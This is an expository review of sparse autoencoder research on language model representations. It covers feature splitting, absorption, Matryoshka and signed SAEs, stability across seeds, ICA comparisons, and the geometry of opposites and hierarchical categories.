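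In the first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents were novel, or 43% of the larger dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent is active, compared with 0.48 where it is inactive. The smaller SAE was evidently missing something that this latent captures, so not all the latents added in a larger dictionary come from splitting existing ones.

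The cosine shortcut can misclassify latents, though. Suppose a new latent is an equal mixture of old latents that are perpendicular to one another. If it mixes two, its cosine with each is 0.71, and it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent. If it mixes three, the cosine is 0.58, so it counts as novel even though the smaller dictionary already contains all three old latents. For two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.4, which would classify equal mixtures of up to six as reconstruction latents.

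### Parts and conjunctions

Some of the reconstruction latents were mixtures that closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, rather than splits from a single one. To explain why, Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). One dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for any coloured shape. Another could have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active.

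To put numbers on this, let blue be the direction (1, 0) and square be (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). Both dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a blue square | Sum of activations | Penalty if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | *blue* at 1, *square* at 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Combinations | 9 | *blue square* at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

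The nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, although the model in this example has no separate feature for blue squares. An SAE with only six latents can't use this solution. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain such combinations because they have more room for them.

A narrow latent can therefore be a part of a broader quality or a conjunction of several qualities, and only the first is a subdimension. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the property that makes the latent narrow also occurs without the broader quality. *Comma* is a part of *punctuation* because commas are always punctuation, while *blue square* is a conjunction because squares are often other colors. By the same test, a latent for grief might be a conjunction of emotion and loss, if the model uses the same direction for loss in unemotional text about bankruptcy.

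#### Decomposing the latents

Leask and colleagues looked for conjunctions by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the latents in the first. They trained it to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents that included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

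Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So the larger dictionary's latents are often combinations of directions that a smaller dictionary learns.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. This is far more than expected if the directions were unrelated, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the remaining 45% is substantial, and some of it may be specific to Einstein. Like the first SAE, the meta-SAE is also trained to favor short descriptions, so *scientist* might decompose further.

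### Feature absorption

In a larger dictionary, a broad latent can also remain but stop activating on some of the words it used to cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes an SAE with 300 latents, trained on a small model of children's stories. One latent was active on female words, including *she*, *girl*, *Lily* and *Sue*. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on *Lily* or *Sue* because each name now had its own latent, an effect researchers call absorption.

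The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. If being female adds (1, 0) and being Lily adds (0, 1), then *Lily* is always (1, 1). If each latent points along one of these two directions, their activations sum to 2. If the *Lily* latent points along (1, 1) instead, its activation is 1.41 and the female latent can stay off.

Absorption makes it risky to infer a quality's structure from where its latents are active. It makes the broad latent seem to mean "female, except Lily and Sue", which is not a plausible subdimension. It also makes the broad and narrow latents look mutually exclusive, although the broad quality includes the narrow one.

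Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this follows from the training objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. A *comma* latent that is active only alongside a *punctuation* latent breaks this rule, so training will change one or both. The proof assumes an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best activations, but real SAEs also satisfied the conditions on their training data.

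Dorrell's result weakens the case for subdimensions. When a sparse autoencoder splits a broad quality into narrow ones, the split doesn't show that the model lacks the broad quality or that it uses the narrow ones, because the autoencoder's training objective would produce a split in either case.

### Keeping broad and narrow latents together

Bussmann and colleagues changed the objective to avoid these problems. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. On Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, the next was the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

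Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for *Lily* is not. If the female latent switches off for *Lily*, the smallest dictionary reconstructs *Lily* badly, and the loss rises. Training therefore has a reason to keep the broad latent complete.

To measure absorption, the researchers checked how often the latents for a word's first letter failed to activate and a latent for the specific word took over. With about 40 latents active at a time, the results were:

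| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained in hidden states | 72% | 70% |
| Variance a meta-SAE explains in the latents' directions | 55% | 42% |

The last row comes from a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents each. It suggests that Matryoshka latents overlap less with one another and so include fewer conjunctions, although 42% is still a lot.

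These results show that much of the splitting in standard SAEs can be avoided with a small loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the model itself has broad and narrow levels, since the researchers chose the number of nested dictionaries and their sizes. With ten dictionaries instead of five, absorption fell slightly further, but the latents became harder to interpret. *Tree SAE* (2026) also tries to learn broad and narrow features together, and its levels may likewise reflect the SAE's design rather than the model's structure.

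### Splitting as a division of sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define these terms by treating a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. If θ is the set for a broad latent and θ₁, θ₂, … θᵣ are the sets for narrower ones, feature splitting means

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with almost no overlap between any two of them

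The narrow sets together cover the broad one. They hardly overlap, because the sparsity penalty discourages activating several latents on the same input. In absorption, the latent for the broad concept does not activate on some inputs that belong to a narrow concept.

The lack of overlap is a problem for reading a split as a list of subdimensions. A word can have several subdimensions at once, in different amounts. *Bittersweet*, for example, is both positive and negative. A split is more like a set of categories, where each input belongs to only one. The nine coloured shapes are categories of this kind, whereas the six colours and shapes overlap because each input has both a colour and a shape. We would therefore expect clean splits from conjunctions as well as from parts.

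In their test on language, Zhang and colleagues checked whether SAEs preserve a hierarchy that must exist, since every word that begins with *st* also begins with *s*. In each of 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they matched each prefix with the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens. The longer prefix's latent was active on a strict subset of the tokens that activated the shorter prefix's latent in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes had the same latent, and in 29%, neither set of tokens contained the other. The latent for *tw* was nested under the one for *w* instead of the one for *t*, because the latents seemed to track letters near the start of a word rather than exactly the first letter.

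Absorption also looked less like a narrow concept taking over part of a broad one, because almost none of the absorbing latents were contained in the letter's latent, and about half of the tokens they covered didn't start with that letter.

Categories of meaning did somewhat better than spelling, which this test covers. When the smallest latent containing most of another latent's tokens was fairly specific, it usually represented a broader category, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. But weekday latents mostly fell outside the latent for time, so a search for subdimensions of time that collected only the latents inside the *time* latent would miss them.

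### Whether different training runs agree

A subdimension that belongs to the model should also reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder weights. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in no other run.

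Larger dictionaries agreed less, which casts some doubt on the hope that a big enough dictionary would converge on the true features. But agreement also depends heavily on the SAE's design. Leask and colleagues used the simpler kind, which penalizes activations, and found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with that kind than with TopK SAEs.

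*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each individual latent returns. In the main experiment, the researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared several designs:

| SAE design | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
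|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases and meanings, while unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

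The unstable latents, however, lay in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that subspace was similar from run to run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs find the same region and divide it differently. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Every run found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, whereas the SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time.

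The same could happen to the plane of positive and negative emotion. If a model's emotional words are spread fairly evenly across the plane, an SAE might find it reliably but give a different set of subdimensions on each run. Curved features could have the same effect.

### Random baselines

A convincing description of a latent doesn't show that the latent is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

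Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one baseline, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored about 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 at recognising a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

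This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. The stricter baseline, which keeps its random directions completely fixed, is more informative. In one comparison it explained only 58% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE, so training does find better directions. But in another comparison, it and the trained SAE both scored 0.70 at recognising concepts. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often fit a concept by luck, so finding a latent that seems to track negative emotion is weak evidence that the model has such a subdimension.

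Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 features, though they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so an SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss a rare subdimension.

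### Whether there is a natural number of subdimensions

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for natural units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every embedding is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and prove that this list is unique under certain conditions. Any shorter list that describes the embeddings exactly must use at least twice as many features for some embeddings. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole list should still recover its most common features if it allows the right number of active latents.

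If the theory is right, latents from small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on passage embeddings from two large models. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger dictionary sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents, whereas principal components mostly shared none. Some broad latents for places, species and word beginnings disappeared as dictionaries grew but returned in the largest ones, which suggests that splitting can be temporary.

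This seems to contradict Dorrell, who shows that a wider dictionary keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction in it has its own latent, but the two results rest on different assumptions about sparsity. Dorrell's objective penalizes any amount of activation, so replacing two latents with one always reduces the penalty. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, up to K latents can be active without penalty. If K is 2, six latents for three colours and three shapes can represent every coloured shape exactly, so using nine latents for the combinations has no advantage. If K is 1, only the nine combination latents can represent every coloured shape exactly.

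The uniqueness proof also requires features to combine at many relative strengths. This matters for semantic dimensions, on which words differ by degree. Suppose a pale blue square is (0.3, 1). The colour and shape latents rebuild it exactly, with a total loss of 0.13 if λ is 0.1. The *blue square* latent can only produce equal amounts of both, so its closest reconstruction is (0.65, 0.65), with a total loss of about 0.34. A dictionary could add another latent for pale blue squares, but it would need one for every shade. Conjunctions should therefore be less of a problem for qualities that vary smoothly and independently than for categories that are either present or absent.

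The evidence for persistence is encouraging but limited. The 70% of 4,000 latents that persisted amount to about 2% of the largest dictionary, and they are probably the most common features. No larger dictionary has been used to test the finest distinctions, where subdimensions would often be. No one knows the right K for a real model in advance, either.

Sparse autoencoders cannot currently show how many subdimensions emotion, time or any other quality naturally has, because the number of narrow latents depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and, in many designs, the seed. Some latents do seem to be more than products of these choices, because they recur across sizes and runs. To count the subdimensions of emotion, researchers would need to find the emotional latents that recur in this way, remove those that represent conjunctions, and check by steering that each remaining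 latent has its own effect. The count might still grow with larger dictionaries, but it would be more meaningful if it levelled off.

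## Whether opposites share one direction in sparse decompositions

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cannot represent opposites as the two ends of one latent, because their latent activations never fall below zero. If an SAE has separate latents for happiness and sadness, the split may therefore come from the SAE and not from the language model. Newer SAEs that allow negative activations often reconstruct hidden states better, but the positive and negative sides of a latent rarely have opposite meanings.

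### Why a non-negative latent has only one end

Suppose a model represents temperature along a single direction d. A word's hidden state then contains αd, where α is 2 for something hot, −2 for something cold and 0 for most words. A latent with direction d and activation f adds fd to the reconstruction. It can match 2d, but it cannot match −2d unless f is negative. Two latents, one pointing along d and the other along −d, can match both:

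αd = max(α, 0) × d + max(−α, 0) × (−d)

For α = −2, the first term is 0 and the second is 2 × (−d). The SAE would have a "hot" latent and a "cold" latent, even though the model in this example has one two-sided axis.

A single latent could still represent both opposites, because an SAE also adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. If the constant included −2d, the latent could have an activation of 4 for hot things, 2 for neutral words and 0 for cold things. But it would then be active on almost every word, which training discourages.

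Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace the sign constraint to sparse coding, an older problem that SAEs solve approximately. Given a dictionary D and a constant vector b, the task is to find the activations z that minimise

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty for using too many latents. One standard method repeats two steps. It changes z in the direction that reduces the error, then adjusts the result to take account of the penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step gives each latent a score, u = Dᵀ(x − b). The second finds the v that minimises

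½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

An SAE's encoder performs these two steps once, with learned weights in place of Dᵀ and b. Zhu and colleagues show that three common designs come from three choices of R, each combined with a rule that no activation may be negative:

| Penalty | What happens to a score u | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the activations | Becomes u − λ, or 0 if that is negative | ReLU |
| Number of active latents | Stays u if it is at least √(2λ), otherwise becomes 0 | JumpReLU |
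| No more than k active latents | Stays u if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise becomes 0 | TopK |

The JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) because keeping a score u adds a penalty of λ, while setting it to zero adds ½u² to the error. Setting a score of −3 to zero would add as much error as setting a score of 3 to zero, so sparsity gives no reason to discard negative scores. They are discarded only because a separate rule excludes them.

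### Keeping the largest magnitudes

AbsTopK drops that rule. It keeps the k scores with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs. For the scores (3, −4, 1, 0.5) and k = 2, the two methods give

TopK: (3, 0, 1, 0)

AbsTopK: (3, −4, 0, 0)

If the four directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is 16.25 for TopK and 1.25 for AbsTopK. But TopK can reach the same error as AbsTopK if it has a fifth latent that points the opposite way from the second. That latent's score is 4, so TopK keeps the 4 and the 3.

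In the same way, adding a reversed copy of each latent turns any AbsTopK SAE into a TopK SAE with twice as many latents. With equal numbers of latents, AbsTopK therefore has twice as many directions available. It could reconstruct hidden states better for that reason alone, even if none of its latents had opposite meanings for positive and negative activations.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of latents. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, with 16 latents for every dimension of the hidden state. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings. It also usually did best on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden state:

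loss recovered = (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

Each L is the model's prediction loss when the hidden state is replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, replaced by zeros, or left unchanged. If these losses are 3.5, 8 and 3, respectively, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss.

On six benchmark tasks, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. In one loss, on Qwen3-4B, a classifier restricted to a few latents scored 0.81 with AbsTopK and 0.84 with TopK. Many of the wins are by only 0.01 or 0.02, and Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error.

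AbsTopK scored highest in all eight comparisons on a task that uses pairs of categories such as male and female. The task starts with a classifier that relies on gender to recognise professions. Researchers delete latents related to gender and measure how much the classifier improves. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35 and the next best method scored 0.28. However, if the researchers delete the same number of latents from each SAE, AbsTopK has a built-in advantage, because deleting one of its signed latents removes two directions, while deleting an ordinary latent removes one.

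Zhu and colleagues also steered two of the models to behave more safely. AbsTopK latents worked about as well as a direction built from labelled examples, scoring 81.3 against 80.6 on a safety benchmark in one layer of Qwen3-4B and 79.0 against 80.0 in another. This steering goes only one way along each direction, so the results don't show whether both ends of a latent are meaningful.

Allowing negative activations doesn't always improve reconstruction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) compared AbsTopK, which allows them, with a gated SAE that didn't. A gated SAE calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. With 64 latents active at a time on one part of Pythia-1B, the gated SAE explained 71.1% of the variance and AbsTopK explained 66.6%.

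### What signs save

Wieciech and colleagues built a signed version of the gated SAE. Each latent's activation is positive when its score is above an upper threshold, negative when the score is below a lower one, and zero in between.

They calculate how many latents this should save. If an ordinary SAE needs H latents for H features, and a fraction p of those features come in opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only

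H(1 − p/2)

For example, if 200 of 1,000 features form 100 opposite pairs, 900 signed latents are enough. In the models tested, each direction takes 2,048 numbers and the signed design adds only three per latent, so it needs fewer numbers in total once more than about 0.3% of features belong to pairs.

On artificial data made from 128 two-sided axes, a signed SAE with 128 latents worked as intended, with almost exactly the same error as an ordinary gated SAE with 256.

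The researchers then tested Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B at three places in a middle layer: the output of attention (which moves information between positions in the text), the output of the feed-forward network (which processes each position separately), and the hidden state after both. They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to a gated SAE with 32,768, again with 64 active at a time. On the feed-forward outputs, the signed SAE explained 1.6 percentage points more of the variance in Pythia and 2.2 points more in SmolLM3. In the other four comparisons, the signed SAE ranged from 0.8 points worse to 0.05 points better.

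A signed latent therefore seems to replace about two ordinary ones, but most of the larger SAE's latents were dead (they never activated). For Pythia's feed-forward outputs, 74% were dead, so the larger SAE had about 8,600 working latents, while the signed SAE had over 16,000. A gated SAE with 16,384 latents also did about as well as the larger one there, so matching the larger one was not a demanding test. The signed design evidently keeps latents in use, but measuring how much the signs themselves contribute would require comparing SAEs with equal numbers of working directions.

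### Whether the two sides have opposite meanings

Zhu and colleagues give one example of a latent whose positive and negative sides have opposite meanings. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word *man* or *woman*, and found a latent that was positive for *man* and negative for *woman*. They selected this example and don't count how many other latents follow the same pattern. One latent among thousands could fit this contrast by luck. They also don't show whether neutral words such as *person* fall near zero.

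Latents are commonly used on both the positive and negative sides. Wieciech and colleagues first measured how many activated at least 32 times on each side in a sample of text. Between 4% and 77% of their own signed latents did, depending on the model, the place in the layer and the size of the SAE. For AbsTopK, the figure was between 60% and 100%.

Opposite meanings are much rarer. The researchers took 150 of their signed latents that were active on both sides and gave two language models 12 passages from each side, without the signs. The models described each side and then classified the relationship between the two. They reached a consensus on 135 latents and found a clear opposition in 2 of them (1.5%), compared with none among random pairings of sides from different latents. They classified the two sides as unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for random pairings and 59% for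 AbsTopK latents.

Both judges correctly labelled all four clear-cut examples included as a check, so they could recognise opposites. But both could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, so some of the failures may reflect obscure latents rather than unrelated meanings. Even so, two oppositions would be only about 4% of the latents in that group. One of the rare oppositions was between concrete, countable nouns and abstract plural nouns.

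The training objective helps explain the mismatch. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally common and have directions with a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. If one signed latent has to represent both, the best possible direction loses a share of their squared length equal to

(1 + c) / 2

When one signed latent represents two features, it loses nothing if they point in exactly opposite directions and half of each if they are perpendicular. Training therefore favours pairing features that point in opposite directions, whatever they mean. Language models may also place unrelated features in opposite directions, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did. A signed latent with unrelated sides could therefore accurately describe the model's geometry.

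The count doesn't rule out two-sided axes in the model, because the signed SAE can miss them. In another artificial test, Wieciech and colleagues packed 16 opposite pairs into two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active at once, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that correctly represented both ends. Real hidden states have far more dimensions, but they also contain many features at once.

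#### Moving a signed latent both ways

Wieciech and colleagues also set latents to strongly positive and strongly negative values, then compared the effects on the model's next-token predictions. They scored each latent by the negative of the correlation between the two effects, so exactly opposite effects score 1. Their signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because moving either way along them disrupted the model similarly.

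They describe a signed latent as a dial that works in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect the model's output, but weak evidence that their two ends represent opposites. If a direction stands for French text, adding it should make French words more likely and subtracting it should make them less likely, which would give a high score even though French has no opposite.

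They also tested pairs of ordinary gated latents that pointed in roughly opposite directions. Activating one and then the other gave scores between −0.38 and −0.71. If the directions were exact opposites, activating one latent would have been almost the same as subtracting the other, and the score should have been high. The pairs were therefore probably not very close to exact opposites, which makes them a poor comparison for a single signed latent.

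### Components that are free to have two ends

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a useful comparison because it allows negative values but still usually finds one-sided components. It first whitens the embeddings, then rotates the axes until the distribution of words along each axis is as far from a bell curve as possible. A mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the axes that look least like one are probably the least mixed.

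Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings. On a typical component, most words score near zero and a few score far from it. They named each component after its highest-scoring word, such as *cars*, *dishes* or *italian*. *Ferrari* scores high on *cars* and *italian*, while *sushi* scores high on *japanese* and *dishes*. Cars and dishes have no obvious opposites, so a one-sided dimension is a natural way to represent them.

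Skewness measures how lopsided the words' positions on a component are. To calculate it, the positions are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their cubes are averaged. If one of ten words lies at 3 and the other nine lie at −1/3, the skewness is 2.67. If one lies at 2.24, one at −2.24 and eight at 0, the skewness is 0. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that ICA components were much more skewed than principal components. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, they flipped components where necessary to make the skewness positive, so only its size is informative.

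In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, Musil and Mareček (2022) counted one-sided components in 512-dimensional embeddings. They assigned each word to the component on which it had the largest positive or negative value. They called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its words were on the same side. On average over several runs, about 361 components were one-sided and 161 were not. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a component with 29% of its words on the other side still counts as one-sided.

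Musil and Mareček also tested whether people could make sense of each end of a component. Participants saw four words from one end and one intruder from elsewhere, and had to pick the intruder. They succeeded for 42% of the ends, compared with 20% by guessing. If both ends of every component had a clear meaning, the figure would approach 100%. If only one end did, it would be about 60%, including lucky guesses. Musil and Mareček conclude that the components usually have a meaning in only one direction and represent features that words either have or lack.

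These components also recur across separately trained embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on each language's embeddings, matched the components across languages, and used them to translate English words into five other languages. The top-ranked translation was correct 19% of the time, compared with 1% when they used principal components. They also found similar components in BERT's hidden states, so the result extends beyond fixed word vectors.

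However, ICA favors axes along which the data are far from a bell curve. Suppose that out of every ten words, one is joyful, one is sorrowful and eight are neutral, and that positive and negative emotion are separate coordinates. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails, is 5.1 along either coordinate, 2.0 along their difference (balance) and 0.25 along their sum (intensity). ICA would therefore choose axes close to the positive and negative coordinates, although balance and intensity describe the same plane. If joy and sorrow instead lay at the two ends of a single line, no rotation could separate them and ICA should find a two-sided component.

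The many one-sided components are therefore evidence that embeddings don't consist mainly of two-sided axes. They are weaker evidence about any particular pair of opposites. ICA can't find more components than the embedding has dimensions, so a contrast that applies to few words, such as hot and cold, may not get its own component.

### The directions of antonym latents

Researchers can test the argument that ordinary SAEs split two-sided axes into two latents. If *hot* and *cold* are two halves of one axis, their latents should point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1.

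The latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, don't fit this prediction. In a small comparison of 20 pairs of antonym latents in each of two layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was close to that of random pairs. Some pairs of latents point in nearly opposite directions, but their meanings are usually unrelated. In one pair with a cosine of −0.92, one latent responds to recipes and the other to baseball.

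The latents for two opposites can have a cosine near zero even if they differ in sign along a shared axis, because opposites also share some meaning. Suppose the first coordinate means "about temperature" and the second runs from cold to hot. If the *hot* latent is (1, 1) and the *cold* latent is (1, −1), their cosine is 0, although they are exact opposites on the second coordinate. A better test would estimate the shared part from neutral words such as *thermometer*, remove it from both latents, and compare what remains.

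A small steering test on the same SAEs gives some support to one-sided dimensions. Adding the direction of a sadness latent made 8 of 20 replies to "How are you?" sad. Subtracting the direction of a happiness latent made only 2 of 20 sad and left 15 neutral, so it did not have the same effect as adding sadness. With so few replies, the difference could be partly chance, or the subtraction may have been too weak.

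### What would show that a model uses two-sided axes

If a signed SAE reconstructs hidden states better than an ordinary SAE of the same size, that shows signs are an efficient code, because storing a sign takes far less space than storing a second direction. The saving is the same whether a direction's two sides represent opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*, or unrelated topics, such as recipes and baseball. Evidence that the model itself uses two-sided axes therefore has to come from what the directions mean and how they affect the model's behavior.

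If a signed latent's two sides seem opposed, one could test it on new words. For a latent that represents a two-sided temperature axis, *warm* and *cool* should fall between *hot* and *cold*, and words unrelated to temperature should fall near zero. An ordinary SAE with twice as many latents, trained on the same hidden states, should also learn a separate latent for each half of the axis, and the two should point in opposite directions after their shared component is removed.

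Steering would then show whether the model uses both ends. Adding the direction while the model processes neutral text should make words like *hot* and *burning* more likely, and subtracting it should make words like *cold* and *freezing* more likely. If subtracting it only makes the hot words less likely, the dimension is one-sided. Wieciech and colleagues have already measured how their signed latents change the probability of every token, so they could first check which words become more likely at each end.

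## Hierarchies, circles and other ways to organise meaning

Many words have no opposite but are related in other ways. A mammal is a kind of animal and can't also be a bird, while Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday in a week that repeats. Language models seem to represent such relations with triangles, circles and other shapes that don't fit on a single two-sided axis. Most of these shapes apply to different kinds of words than antonym axes do, so they limit where polarity applies but don't refute it.

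### Broad and narrow categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier theory of whitened spaces from contrasts such as male–female to categories such as *animal*. The theory concerns the output vectors that a model uses in its last step to score each possible next word.

Adding the *animal* vector to the context should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. Otherwise the vector would mix *animal* with *mammal*. As an example, let the output vectors be (1, 1) for *dog*, (1, −1) for *eagle* and (0, 0) for *oak*, and let the category vectors be

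animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1), bird = (1, −1)

Adding the *animal* vector raises the scores of *dog* and *eagle* by 1 each and leaves *oak* unchanged, so the odds of *dog* against *eagle* stay the same. If the *animal* vector were (1, 0.5), *dog* would gain 1.5 and *eagle* only 0.5. Adding the *mammal* vector raises *dog* by 2 and leaves *eagle* and *oak* unchanged.

In this example, mammal − animal is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to *animal*. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any narrower category inside a broader one, provided that vectors with the required effects exist:

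animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

animal · (bird − mammal) = 0

The *mammal* vector therefore contains a full copy of the *animal* vector, plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

A similar argument applies to mutually exclusive categories. If the vectors for *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* lay on one line, no step along it could make *fish* more likely without also changing the odds of *mammal* against *bird*. If the model can adjust each probability freely, the three vectors must form a triangle, and the vectors for four categories must form a tetrahedron. These shapes, which have one more corner than they have dimensions, are called simplices.

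With only two categories, the simplex is a line segment. If we subtract the *animal* vector from the other two in the example, *mammal* becomes (0, 1) and *bird* becomes (0, −1). They now point in opposite directions although their meanings aren't opposites. Adding a third category may therefore turn a two-sided axis between two categories into a triangle.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose output vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words, looking for a direction along which those words were close together and far from other words.

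Held-out members of a category scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the words in a category share a direction.

The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0, as predicted. It was far from 0 when the researchers replaced the parent with a random category, so high dimensions alone don't explain the result. Two unrelated vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), may be perpendicular, but subtracting the first from the second gives (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the first.

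The overlap between the word lists is a more serious problem, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. Suppose a parent category has four words with perpendicular vectors of length 1, its child category has two of those words, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the child's vector with the parent's is 1/4, and so is the dot product of the parent's vector with itself. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. The shuffled vectors in Gemma did give cosines near 0.

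To break this overlap, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each category. The cosines for shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near 0. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning. But if mammal words share a direction, any large sample of them will give nearly the same vector as the full list, and the full list tends to give a perpendicular difference anyway. The fitting method also tends to produce an *animal* vector along which all animal words, including mammals, have similar positions. So the control mostly confirms that the categories have stable vectors.

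Sibling categories give better evidence of a hierarchy. Siblings close together in WordNet, such as *mammal* and *bird*, had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Shared words can't explain the similarity, because siblings generally have few or none in common.

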